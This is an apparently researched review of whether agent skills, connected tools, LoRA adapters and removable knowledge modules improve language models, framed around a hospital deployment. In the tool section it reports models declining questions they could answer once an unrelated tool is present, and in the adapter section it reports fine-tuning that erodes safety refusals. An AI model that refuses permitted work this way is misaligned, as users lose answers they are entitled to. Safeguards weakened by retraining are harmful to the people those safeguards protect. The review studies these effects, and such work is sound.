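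Other results also look like chance. Six skills raised the average score in all four configurations, and five lowered it in all four. If the direction of each change were random, about six of the 98 skills (98 ÷ 2⁴) would raise the score in all four and about six would lower it in all four. Across skills, the correlation between effects in any two configurations was between −0.11 and 0.21, so a skill's effect in one barely predicted its effect in another. The simplest explanation, as for the effects that changed sign between harnesses, is that most of these skills do little in any configuration and the measured differences are mostly noise.

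The verdicts on viper-configuration and asyncio-patterns are much more convincing than the other four, because the effects were large and in the same direction in all four configurations. Viper-configuration raised the average by 17.7 points, and asyncio-patterns lowered it by 17.0. The other four skills changed the average by 3 to 5 points, and a repeat of the study might not find those effects.

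### The skill that supplied a missing step

A program can get its settings from several places, such as a file, the operating system or a value the user types in. Viper, a library of ready-made code for the Go programming language, collects these settings and selects which one to use when they conflict. In one of the ten tasks for the Viper skill, an agent had to write a settings loader for Hugo, a program that builds websites. The loader had to give a direct override priority over a setting from the operating system, and that setting priority over the file.

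Without the skill, the agent wrote its own parser for the settings file and passed 26.7% of the tests, while with the skill it used Viper and passed 93.3%. The other tasks followed a similar pattern. All 40 runs with the skill used Viper, compared with 20 of the 40 without it, and the average score rose from 59.6% to 77.3%. Agents that wrote their own loaders often passed their own tests but failed the benchmark's tests on points such as which setting should take precedence.

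So the skill told agents to use the established library, a step they otherwise skipped half the time. Its value outside the benchmark is less clear. According to Han and colleagues, solutions are expected to use Viper, but the prompt that produced the tasks forbids revealing the skill's methods. Agents without the skill may therefore have lost points for failing to guess a preference that a real user would state. Anyone who knows they want Viper could probably get much of the benefit by adding "use Viper" to the request, so the skill would be more valuable to someone who has never heard of Viper.

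### The skill that did harm, and the template that explains another failure

The asyncio skill lowered the average score from 83.2% to 66.2%, with losses on eight of ten tasks. This is the best evidence in either benchmark that a well-meant skill can make an agent worse. But the cause is uncertain. Han and colleagues say in their summary that harmful skills make agents follow the skill's templates over the task's instructions. When they discuss asyncio itself, they blame broad, poorly matched guidance, and they don't examine a failed run.

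The case they do work through involves a different skill, one for GitHub Actions, a service that automatically runs jobs such as software tests. The task asked for four job files in a folder called ci. Without the skill, Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code put them there and passed all 16 tests. The skill contains a template for almost the same kind of file, and the template's first line gives a different location, the folder where GitHub looks for jobs to run. With the skill, the agent put its files under that folder. The tests checked for them in ci, and 14 of the 16 failed.

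The same mistake on two other tasks accounts for the rest of this skill's 22.8-point loss with Haiku. In the other three configurations, the skill changed the average by at most slightly more than 2 points, and its overall effect wasn't statistically significant. The template problem therefore badly affected only one of the four configurations. The tests scored the work as almost a complete failure, although a programmer could have moved the files in a minute. A hospital agent would do more damage if an example in a skill led it to file a note in the wrong patient's record.

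Han and colleagues argue that misplaced files are typical of harmful skills. In 118 pairs of runs, the score was at least 50 points lower with the skill than without it. Files were missing or misplaced in 39 of the runs with the skill and in none of the runs without it. But selecting pairs by that score gap almost guarantees this pattern, because a run with missing files could hardly have scored 50 points higher than the other. The same check is needed on the 122 or so pairs in which the skill raised the score by at least 50 points. If files were missing or misplaced in a third of those runs without the skill, then agents misplace files now and then whether or not they have a skill. The paper doesn't report that figure.

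### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The choice of models explains little of the difference, because two models were tested in both studies. Kimi K2.6 gained 20.6 points in SkillsBench and GPT-5.4 Mini gained 11.5, but both changed by less than one point on average in Han and colleagues' tests. These two models ran in different harnesses in the two studies, but stronger models gained 18 to 20 points in SkillsBench with Codex and Claude Code, which Han and colleagues used. Agents failing to find the programming skills can't explain the difference either, because the harness loaded the skills at the start of each run.

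Subject matter explains some of the gap. Software engineering is among the fields that gained least in SkillsBench, and its gain is about 6 points if its one exceptional task is excluded.

Selection probably explains more of the 16.6-point gain. Li and colleagues asked contributors for tasks that skills make significantly easier, and rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference with and without skills. They also took their skills from the top quarter of public skills by quality, with an average score of 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for all public skills. They describe the result as an optimistic scenario. If skills would have made no difference on any of the 313 rejected tasks, the average gain over all 400 would be 3.6 points. That is an extreme assumption, and the real figure is likely to be higher, because reviewers rejected many tasks for other reasons, such as artificial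 data. Still, the choice of tasks could account for a large part of the gain.

The starting scores of 76.6% and 33.9% measure different things, so we can't assume that the agent with the higher score improved less because it had less room to improve. Li and colleagues count a task as passed only if the work passes every check, while Han and colleagues average the share of tests passed. If an agent goes from passing 14 of 15 checks to passing all 15, its score rises from 0% to 100% on the first measure and from 93% to 100% on the second.

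In the programming study, both runs passed every test in only a third of the pairs, so most pairs had room for improvement. In another 36%, both runs failed exactly the same tests. Either the skills didn't help with what was wrong, or some of the tests were faulty. Li and colleagues require a reference solution that passes every check, which proves that a task is possible. Han and colleagues describe no such safeguard but plan to have people review the tests in future.

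A skill also had less to add in the programming tasks, because the prompt used to generate them required each description to contain everything the reader needs, including file locations and edge cases. The flood task, by contrast, depends on knowing which statistical method the profession uses.

### Replacing a curated skill with a public one

An experiment by Cheng and colleagues helps to separate these explanations because it varies the skill while keeping the task the same. They took the 23 SkillsBench tasks that come with a single skill and looked for alternatives among 37,596 public skills. For each task, they used keyword and semantic search to narrow the candidates to 50. Claude Opus 4.6 then read those in full and ranked the five most relevant. Three configurations attempted every task three times with each candidate.

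| Configuration | No skill | Benchmark's own skill | Top-ranked public skill | Average of the five public skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.2% | 49.3% | 42.0% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenClaw | 29.0% | 44.9% | 40.6% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 17.4% | 18.8% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

Averaged over the three configurations, the benchmark's own curated skill added about 10 points, while the top-ranked relevant public skill added about 5 on the same tasks. SkillsBench selected these tasks because skills help with them, so a buyer with ordinary tasks might gain less than 5 points from a public skill.

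Relevance was also a poor guide to which public skill would help. The top-ranked skill scored only 0.4 points higher than the average of the five. In 16 of the 69 combinations of task and configuration, at least one lower-ranked skill beat it, although with three runs per skill some of these results must be luck. The ranking might still be useful for narrowing 37,596 skills to five, but the experiment can't show that because nobody tried the irrelevant ones.

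In one task, the agent has to clean up laboratory results recorded in a mixture of units. The top-ranked skill, a medical unit converter, can convert a value only if the user specifies both the original unit and the target unit, so the agent still has to do the difficult part, which is working out the original unit. The second-ranked skill, for cleaning clinical data, includes reference ranges that help to detect values in the wrong unit, as well as a rule for removing incomplete records.

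Cheng and colleagues turned this observation into a score. A language model breaks the task into separate operations and judges how well the skill supports each one:

score = (F + 0.5P − C) ÷ N

Here N is the number of operations the task needs, F is how many the skill fully supports, P is how many it partly supports, and C is how many it handles in a way that conflicts with the task. A skill that fully supports two of eight operations, partly supports two and does not cover the other four scores (2 + 1) ÷ 8, or 0.375.

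Choosing the skill with the highest score, instead of the one ranked most relevant, raised pass rates by 4.4 points in two configurations and 5.8 in the third. Each rate comes from 69 runs, so those gains amount to three or four extra passes. The researchers also got the idea from these same tasks, and they say it needs testing on others. Still, comparing a skill's steps with the steps of the job takes a buyer little effort, and it would have exposed the unit converter's gap.

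### The same skills in nine configurations

In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues ran all 87 SkillsBench tasks with three models in each of three harnesses. The benchmark's skills raised the average pass rate in all nine configurations, by 4.6 to 19.5 points. But on 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped some configurations and hurt others.

Each pass rate comes from only three runs, so many of these reversals could be chance. The reversal on the exam-scheduling task, which DeepSeek in Codex solved only without the skills, is more believable than most because that task also ties for the largest average loss in SkillsBench.

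Skills didn't make up for a weak model. In every harness, GPT-5.5 started higher than Qwen3.5-27B and gained 3 to 8 points more from the skills. Qwen in Codex passed 2.3% of tasks without skills and 6.9% with them. Li and colleagues do report cases of a weaker model with skills outscoring a stronger one without them. For instance, MiniMax M2.7 scored 34.9% with skills, while GLM 5.1 scored 32.7% without them. But GLM 5.1 scored 58.4% with skills.

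Results can differ even between tests of the same model and harness. Both teams tested GPT-5.5 in Codex on the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues measured a rise from 46.8% to 66.5%, while Cheng and colleagues measured a rise from 42.2% to 54.0%. The 12-point difference between the final scores is too large to be luck. It may be due to settings, such as the time limit or the amount of reasoning allowed, or to software changes between the two studies. A hospital that uses the same model and harness as a published test could therefore see a much smaller gain.

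### How to find out which explanation is right

Two checks could be done without new runs. Han and colleagues could rescore their 3,920 pairs by counting only complete passes, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Li and colleagues could publish results for the tasks they rejected because skills made no difference. Their reviewers tried submissions with and without skills, so at least some of these results should already exist.

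A new study should draw its tasks from work that people have actually given to agents, choose them before anyone looks at the available skills, and keep every task regardless of the result. Agents would attempt each task without a skill, with a curated skill and with a popular public one. To help explain any gain, the study could also test agents with an unrelated text of the same length as the skill, a condition neither benchmark includes. It could also replace the skill with a one-sentence hint, such as "use Viper", to show whether the other pages of instructions add anything.

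Such a study would need about 500 tasks to detect an average gain of 5 points four times out of five, if the effect of a skill varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 40 points. Confirming the two strongest verdicts would take far fewer tasks, because those effects are more than three times as large. Researchers could write a few dozen new tasks for viper-configuration and asyncio-patterns and run each several times. For asyncio-patterns, they could also remove one part of the skill at a time to find out which part makes agents perform worse.

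## Do added tools help, and what do they do when they are not needed?

Tools help most with tasks that a model can't do alone, and they can lower its score on tasks that it can already do. A tool can change an answer even if the model never calls it, because the harness puts each tool's name, description and parameters (the inputs it accepts) into the text that the model reads. For example, if the hospital connects a tool that looks up laboratory results, the model still reads the tool's description when a pharmacist asks what a normal potassium level is.

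### Gains where the model falls short

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate ordinary computer programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The agents attempted 361 tasks with mouse and keyboard only, then again with the option of using MCP tools. A tool can replace several actions, such as the four or more mouse steps needed to install an extension in a code editor, with a single call.

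With a limit of 15 steps per task, tools raised the success rate of OpenAI's o3 from 8.3% to 20.4% and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 7.4% to 20.5%. Claude 4 Sonnet was much better with the mouse and gained less, going from 30.2% to 35.3% with 15 steps and from 40.1% to 43.3% with 50.

Jia and colleagues had marked 250 tasks on which a tool should save effort. In the 15-step test, Gemini's success rate on those tasks rose from 6.3% to 24.9% with the tools, while on the other 111 it stayed at about 10%. This is good evidence that the tools caused the gain. The gain is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, because many of the tools came from programs that o3 had written to solve the benchmark's own tasks, and few real tools are developed from solutions to the problems users will bring. The team did remove tools that fitted only one task.

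Tests of more recent models also show large gains, along with losses. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave models school maths problems and the option of running Python code. They first had each model try every problem eight times without the tool. Problems it solved at least half the time counted as easy for that model, and the rest as hard.

The tool raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on hard problems from 11.9% to 62.9% and GPT-5.2's from 11.2% to 17.0%, but it lowered their scores on easy problems, from 98.0% to 86.5% for Gemini and from 99.3% to 95.0% for GPT-5.2. Across six frontier models, scores rose by an average of 29.6 points on hard problems and fell by 6.8 on easy ones. Based on those averages, the tool improves the overall score only if more than about 19% of the problems are hard for the model.

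Luck inflates the gains somewhat, because the scores used to sort the problems also serve as the baseline. A model that was unlucky on a problem in its first eight tries will tend to do better next time, with or without a tool. But luck can't plausibly explain Gemini's loss, since a group of problems with a 98% score can't contain many lucky successes.

### The same question with and without a tool

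Older benchmarks often check whether a model avoids using an irrelevant tool, but a model can do that and still fail to answer the question. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured whether the answer was right.

The test has 500 pairs of questions on ten subjects, with one tool for each subject. In each pair, one question needs the tool, such as what the weather in Paris is now. The other is on the same subject, but the tool can't answer it and the model shouldn't need help, such as which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. Six models answered the questions that don't need the tool twice, first without it and then with it available. The first run shows that a model can answer these questions unaided, so a large fall in correct answers in the second run must come from the tool's presence.

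The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%, but the models differed enormously:

| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, unneeded tool available | Runs in which the model called it | Correct, with added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
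| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |

Flash-Lite lost 76 points although it rarely called the tool. It correctly identified an anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tool, but replied that it could only provide weather information when a weather tool was available. Llama called the tool in three quarters of runs, so unnecessary calls probably explain more of its loss than of Flash-Lite's.

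Zeng and colleagues' figures also suggest that a tool can do harm even when the model doesn't call it. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.10 calls per easy problem, so it used the tool on at most a tenth of them, yet its score fell by 4.3 points. Either more than 40% of those calls led to a wrong answer where the model would otherwise have been right, or having the tool available caused some of the loss.

Paturi and colleagues think that some models treat the tool's purpose as a limit on what they may answer. The losses were generally largest when the question was closest to what the tool does. For example, when a tool for definite integrals was available, the median model answered only 37% of questions about indefinite integrals.

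To correct the misunderstanding, the team added an instruction telling the model that tools are optional and don't limit its general knowledge, and that it should answer directly if the tool doesn't suit the question. The instruction is four sentences long, though the paper describes it as one. It raised Llama's score by 45.6 points and the six-model average from 63.5% to 88.0%, recovering about 70% of the loss.

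The instruction also made some models use the tool less often when they needed it. On questions that required the tool, GPT-OSS 20B called it 72.4% of the time instead of 94.4%, and its share of correct answers fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. The instruction could bring this model almost no benefit to offset that loss. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of correct answers on these questions fell from 95.4% to 86.8%, but Llama's rose from 35.0% to 87.2%, which helped raise the average for all six models from 79.7% to 88.2%. An operator should therefore test the instruction on its own model before adopting it.

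After an earlier, successful tool call in the same conversation, the models recovered 410 of the 1,056 answers they had lost, but they lost 232 others. Each model tried each question only once per condition, so some of these reversals are probably chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged all the answers, including its own. Neither weakness could easily produce a 76-point fall on simple factual questions.

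### Calls that add nothing

In *Help or Hurdle?*, Song, Zhong and colleagues (2025) told six models to use MCP tools, such as web search and Wikipedia, on existing tests of comprehension, reasoning and programming. They counted only the runs in which a model called a tool, so their results don't show the effect of merely having a tool available.

With tools, performance fell by 9.5% on average, with declines of 1.4% for comprehension, 10.2% for reasoning and 17.0% for programming. The programming figure looks too high, because the published scores average 80.7% without tools and 69.7% with them, a fall of 11 points, or about 14%. Qwen-2.5 accounts for nearly half of that fall. If the scores without tools also cover questions on which the models called no tool, part of the difference may come from comparing different questions.

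Most of these tests need no outside information, and Song and colleagues suggest that the retrieved text interferes with the model's own reasoning. The biggest exception was a maths test on which tools raised GPT-4's score from only 39% to 65%, which fits the pattern in Zeng and colleagues' results.

The same models often failed to call a tool when they needed one. On 160 requests for things like today's weather or obscure facts, GPT-4 called a suitable tool on its first turn 10% of the time and Claude 4 38%. After a follow-up message, the rates rose to 34% and 86%.

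One reason for both mistakes is that models judge their own abilities badly. Zeng and colleagues measured how reliably several models could solve each problem without tools by running each problem 1,024 times. The number of tool calls did not fall steadily as reliability rose. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per problem even on those it solved without tools more than 90% of the time.

Training can make overuse worse. In Zeng and colleagues' account, a call is worth making if

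R × (P_tool − P_alone) > λ × extra cost

where P_tool and P_alone are the chances of a correct answer with and without the tool, R is the value of a correct answer and λ is the weight given to cost. Training that rewards only correct answers sets λ to zero, so even a tiny improvement justifies a call. During training of this kind, one model with 7 billion weights went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls per problem to 6.8.

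The researchers then continued training with a small penalty for each tool call. This cut calls by 67% in a 7-billion-weight model and 61% in a 32-billion-weight one, while accuracy changed by about one point in either direction. These tests covered only maths with Python, but they suggest that developers could remove much of the overuse. A hospital that rents a closed model can't retrain it this way, so it has to rely on instructions or connect fewer tools.

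### What happens as the list grows

A hospital may connect dozens of tools to a model, which then also has to pick the right one. In *HumanMCP*, Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues (2026) used language models to write requests for about 2,800 real tools. They gave three small models 500 of these requests, each with a list containing the right tool and randomly chosen others. The models picked the right tool about 98% of the time from lists of ten and about 88% from lists of 100. Gemini 2.0 Flash picked correctly 87.4% of the time with 500 tools and 65% with 2,000.

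Some of these errors may be harmless. The test accepts only one tool for each request, so an equivalent tool from another server counts as wrong.

Jia and colleagues found a similar loss on real tasks. Their harness normally shows the model only the tools for the program in use. When they showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools instead, its success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5%, and it completed fewer tasks with a tool's help. But shuffling the normal list changed the rate by 2.2 points, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

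A larger library can also contain more of the right tools, so performance doesn't always fall steadily as tools are added. In *Beyond Static Tools*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested libraries of 100, 250 and 500 small programs for scientific calculations. When they used the original question to search for tools, GPT-3.5's accuracy in physics rose with library size, from 60.0% to 62.9% and 64.2%. GPT-4o scored 53.3%, 53.4% and 48.7%. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in materials science fell from 35.8% to 27.4% and 24.0%, both below the 30.1% it reached with no tools.

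Qwen's result is the exception. In 23 of the study's 24 combinations of model, subject and search method, even the largest library beat having no tools. Going from 100 tools to 500 lowered accuracy in 18 of the 24, and the average drop across all 24 was about 2 points. Having some useful tools therefore mattered much more than the size of the library.

Lu and colleagues attribute the losses to near-duplicate tools. Their system turns each tool's description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then retrieves the three tools closest to the request. A larger library contains more tools that resemble the right one, such as two gas calculators with slightly different assumptions. If three of these rank above the right tool, the system does not offer it to the model. Even when the right tool is retrieved, the model still has to distinguish it from similar ones.

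Laddha and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but their results give it some support. Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the right tool from a list of ten 98.4% of the time when the other nine were random. When a search by meaning chose the ten tools that best matched the request, the right tool was among them for 87.6% of requests and Gemini picked it for 76%. It therefore chose correctly in about 87% of the cases where the right tool was on the list. The lists were equally long, but the wrong tools in the second kind matched the request more closely. The two tests may not have used the same requests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

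### Searching for tools on demand

The usual remedy for a long list of tools is to have the system search it and load only the likely ones, much as an agent opens a skill's instructions only when it needs them. With 2,000 tools, searching by meaning raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy from 65% to 76%. A common keyword search lowered it to 59%, because it shortlisted the right tool for only 61% of requests.

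In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* presented a tool that Claude can use to search for other tools. Claude starts with only this search tool and perhaps a few others that it uses often, then searches the rest by name and description and typically loads three to five. In Anthropic's own tests with large tool libraries, the search tool raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. Stacklok, which sells a competing product, points out that neither the tests nor the data are public.

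Anthropic recommends tool search for systems with ten or more tools, but less strongly for small sets or tools the model uses in every session. It also advises developers to write clear tool descriptions. A search for "customer orders" can easily miss a tool described only as "Execute order query".

A model can find the right tool and still fill in its parameters wrongly. For example, a tool's definition may specify that a date is text but not whether the day or the month comes first. In Anthropic's tests, adding sample calls to the definitions raised accuracy on complicated parameters from 72% to 90%.

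Anthropic also lets Claude write a program that calls the tools, so that only the final result enters the context. For example, the program can add up 2,000 expense items and return only the names of the two or three people who exceeded their travel budget. This raised scores on two benchmarks from 25.6% to 28.5% and from 46.5% to 51.2%, again by the company's own figures.

### Which losses newer models have reduced

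Newer models seem to cope better with long lists of tools. Without search, Opus 4.5 scored 30 points higher than Opus 4 in Anthropic's tests. But search still removed 42% of the newer model's errors, compared with 49% of the older one's, so the long list still caused a large share of them.

Models have improved less consistently at handling tools they do not need. Among the models Paturi and colleagues tested, Grok 4.1 Fast and the small GPT-OSS 20B lost almost nothing, while the much more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro lost a third of its answers. Gemini 3 Pro still lost 11 points on easy maths problems. None of these studies includes a model as recent as GPT-5.5, which appears in the skills benchmarks, so the size of the loss in current models is unknown.

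The hospital could measure this loss by asking the model the same set of the hospital's own questions with and without the tools connected. If the model answers fifty ordinary pharmacy questions correctly without tools, a loss like Gemini 2.5 Pro's would mean that it gets about 17 of them wrong with tools connected.

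## Do adapters and removable weight modules change only what they are meant to change?

An adapter can affect answers outside its subject while it is switched on. Switching it off restores the original model exactly, since the original weights are still there. The side effects therefore depend on how the developer trained the adapter and how often the system runs with it switched on.

### The arithmetic of LoRA

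A language model keeps most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), starts from the hypothesis that adapting a model to a new task requires only a simple change to each matrix, which far fewer numbers can describe. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, write the adapted matrix as

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

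The original matrix W stays frozen, and training changes only B and A. B has as many rows as W but only r columns, and A has r rows and as many columns as W. The developer chooses the rank r and the scaling factor α.

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A each have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as W contains.

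The change in behaviour can still be large. Multiplying B by A gives a full matrix of 16.8 million numbers, so the adapter can alter every entry in W. The rank limits how many independent patterns the change can contain, but not how strong they are. At rank 1, A detects one pattern in the input and B adds one pattern to the output. If the input pattern appears in every medical question and the output pattern leads the model towards a refusal, the adapter could make the model refuse all of them.

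Small weight changes can be enough to make a model refuse harmful requests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did this with rank-1 adapters in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a model with 14 billion weights and 48 layers, changing one matrix in each of 16 middle layers was nearly as effective as changing that matrix in every layer.

### Gains from specialised adapters

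Early evidence on specialised medical models was unfavourable. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared medical models with the general models they were built from, choosing a suitable prompt for each. Nearly all the medical language models failed to improve consistently on their base models. OpenBioLLM-70B beat its base model in 30.8% of comparisons and tied in the rest, while Meditron-7B did significantly worse in 76.9% and BioMedGPT-LM-7B in 92.3%.

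A companion paper, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), found limited gains on questions based on real clinical notes. In one test, models had to work out what a clinical acronym stood for, which is close to what the hospital wants from its adapter.

These studies tested older models given further training on medical text, not small adapters in particular. Even so, they show that a tester who uses one fixed prompt for every model and ignores statistical uncertainty may overestimate the benefit of specialisation.

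IBM reports much larger gains on narrower tasks. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of LoRA adapters for systems that fetch documents and answer from them. Each adapter does one job with a defined input and output. IBM's later libraries include adapters that rewrite a search query, judge whether the documents can answer a question, or check an answer against a list of requirements.

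IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* reports that the requirement checker raised the balanced accuracy of Granite 4.1 3B, a small IBM model, from 51% with prompting alone to 84%. Balanced accuracy averages the scores on answers that meet the requirements and answers that don't, so guessing gives 50%. A better prompt might have closed some of the gap, and IBM doesn't describe looking for one, but the adapter could still account for much of the 33-point gain.

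The narrowness of the task probably matters. A developer can collect thousands of examples of a yes-or-no check and easily measure the result, whereas "medicine" covers many tasks that a general model may already do well. Model size may matter too. IBM's own researchers think large models may need such training less.

### Harmless training, weaker safeguards

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the trainer doesn't intend it. According to Xue and Mirzasoleiman, later studies found the same for several kinds of model, with both full retraining and LoRA. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues found that training models to reason using DeepSeek-R1's outputs also made them substantially less safe.

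Developers have tried several remedies:

- They can remove harmful examples from the training data. This keeps the rest of the lesson intact, but it does little when the data is already clean, as a set of clinical notes would be.
- They can mix in examples of safe behaviour. One study found that a few hundred were enough to improve safety during ordinary instruction training. This seems the most practical choice for a hospital that trains its own adapter.
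- They can restrict the change in weights. Safe LoRA, a 2024 method, compares an aligned model with an unaligned one, derives a "safety subspace" from the difference, and projects the adapter's update into it.

Restricting the change can also reduce the benefit, as Ponkshe and colleagues found with similar filters. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that such restrictions often fail for reasoning because a model has to change a lot to learn it.

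Xue and Mirzasoleiman recommend training the model to reason first and adding safety afterwards. The usual problem with this order is that safety training makes the model worse at reasoning, a loss that other researchers have named the "safety tax". When safety training can change all of the model's weights, it alters the model in many directions at once. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected that most of these changes are unnecessary and that a LoRA adapter would avoid them.

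Researchers tested three open reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights. They trained each model twice on harmful requests paired with refusals, once updating all its weights and once updating only a rank-1 adapter. They then measured its answers to 310 harmful requests and its accuracy in maths, science and programming. The adapters made the models about as safe as full training did, and reasoning stayed close to its original level. The 14-billion-weight model became slightly worse at programming and the 8-billion-weight model slightly worse at maths, while the smallest model improved.

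This is good evidence that an adapter can add refusals without much damage to reasoning, but the safety scores call for more caution. Llama Guard 3 rated the safety of the answers, and Feng and colleagues found that refusal phrases can make its ratings wrong. Models trained on refusals are especially likely to produce such phrases. The comparison between the two kinds of training is less affected because both used the same refusals.

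The researchers also didn't test jailbreaks, and their reasoning tests can't measure over-refusal. A model could solve every maths problem and still refuse to help a pharmacist who asks what dose is lethal so that they can avoid it.

### Why the result may not carry over

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain their result with a simplified mathematical model in which each task is a linear regression. If the adapter's rank is high enough to learn the new task, then, apart from a term that becomes negligible under their assumptions,

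loss on the original task ≤ C × (r − r_new) ÷ d

Here r_new is the rank that the new task needs, d measures how many directions the original ability is spread over, and C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero. If the rank is one higher than necessary, the loss can reach about 6.5% of C when d = 15.5, but can't exceed about 0.8% when d = 118.5. An adapter should therefore do least damage when the new behaviour is simple and the old ability is complex.

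The theorem assumes that the two tasks use directions at right angles to each other, which is part of the separation a buyer would want to establish. Ponkshe and colleagues found no such neat division in real models. The two results are compatible because changing one direction can be enough to switch refusals on, even if that direction also affects other behaviour.

When Xue and Mirzasoleiman safety-trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which follows instructions but isn't built for reasoning, LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and usefulness. They suggest that following instructions is a simpler ability than reasoning, so it has a smaller d and is damaged more. The model's size could explain the failure equally well, since it is much smaller than the other three. Testing a reasoning model and an ordinary model of the same size would separate the two explanations.

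The hospital's adapter would add medical skill to a model that already refuses harmful requests. Success in the reverse case, adding safety to a reasoning model, doesn't show that this is harmless.

### Using an adapter for one step only

A system can limit an adapter's side effects by switching it on only for tasks that require it. This is slow with ordinary LoRA. A model stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation to avoid recalculating them. An adapter changes those results, so the model has to reprocess the whole conversation each time the system switches one on.

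In *Activated LoRA*, Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025) apply the adapter only from a chosen token onwards. They prove that the model's internal state for every earlier token is identical to the base model's. The adapter can therefore use the results the base model has already stored for those tokens, then switch off and let the base model continue with its own weights.

This is a stronger guarantee than any test of behaviour could give, but it covers only the text before the adapter starts. The adapter's output can still be wrong, and the rest of the system may act on it. For example, the hospital might use an adapter to decide whether the retrieved documents contain enough information to answer a question. In one of the researchers' tests, such an adapter recognised 81% of the questions that the documents couldn't answer. If the hospital's adapter did equally well, it would miss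 about one in five of these questions, and the base model would try to answer them.

Activating adapters part-way through doesn't seem to make them less accurate on average. Across seven tasks and four models, ordinary LoRA scored 0.6 points higher on average, but the differences on single tasks were large. On one Hindi task with Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary LoRA scored 86% and the activated version 35%, while on another task with the same model, the activated version scored 89% and ordinary LoRA 52%. With so much variation, the true average difference could be about 6 points in either direction. These comparisons don't show how much either kind of adapter improves on the base model.

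The method suits a check or a rewrite. It is less useful to a hospital that wants the adapter to improve every answer about clinical notes, because the adapter would then be active for most of what the model writes.

### One adapter for one version

A LoRA adapter is a correction, BA, fitted to a base model's weights, W. If the maker retrains the base model, W changes, but BA is still fitted to the old weights. If the new weight matrices have different dimensions, BA can't be added to them. If the dimensions match, the adapter will load, but nobody can know whether it still does its job without testing it.

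Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* offered app developers a toolkit for teaching new skills to the language model on a phone or computer. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer who used these adapters explained that each one was tied to a specific version of the model and had to be retrained whenever the model changed. The developer asked when the toolkit for version 27 of the operating systems would appear and was told that Apple had stopped supporting adapters as of that version.

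Toolkit 26.0.0 is the last release and doesn't work with the newer systems. *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, another thread on the forum, directs developers to Apple's Core AI framework. Developers who have kept their training data can normally train a new adapter for each version, but Apple removed that option. A hospital that rents a model faces the same risk that its provider will stop supporting adapter training.

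IBM's adapters are also tied to specific model versions. The adapters released with Granite 3.3 were for Granite 3.2, and IBM promised separate ones for the new model. IBM tries to shield applications from these changes by using Parnas's principle of information hiding. An application asks for a function such as "rewrite this query" through a stable interface, and IBM can replace the adapter behind it. The hospital would not have to rewrite its software, but Greenewald and colleagues note that accuracy may vary significantly between implementations, so it would still have to repeat its tests.

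### Giving a subject its own weights from the start

An adapter is added after a model has spread its knowledge across shared weights. Roland and colleagues, whose removable modules were described earlier, instead separate some of the knowledge during the original training, using a method they call gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. AE Studio carried out the research with Anthropic and published it in July 2026. Training software uses a calculation called a gradient to adjust each weight after a batch of text, and GRAM controls which weights receive that adjustment.

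In each layer of the network, GRAM places a small block of extra neurons for each restricted subject beside the large main block. The output of the layer is

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

E₁ is the main block, which is always on, so m₁ = 1. The other blocks are the modules, and each module's m is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off.

1. When a batch contains general text, the software updates the shared weights. In a fifth of these batches, it also switches on and updates one module chosen at random, so that the model learns to work whether or not a module is present.
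2. When a batch contains virology papers, the main block and the virology module predict the text together. The software always updates the module but updates the shared weights only half the time.
3. After training, the developer removes virology by setting its m to 0 or deleting the module. The other weights stay as they are.

In the main experiment in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the developers deliberately let the shared weights learn some virology, although the paper gives a simpler account in which only the module learns from virology text. Strict separation has a drawback, because knowledge from a restricted subject can improve the rest of the model.

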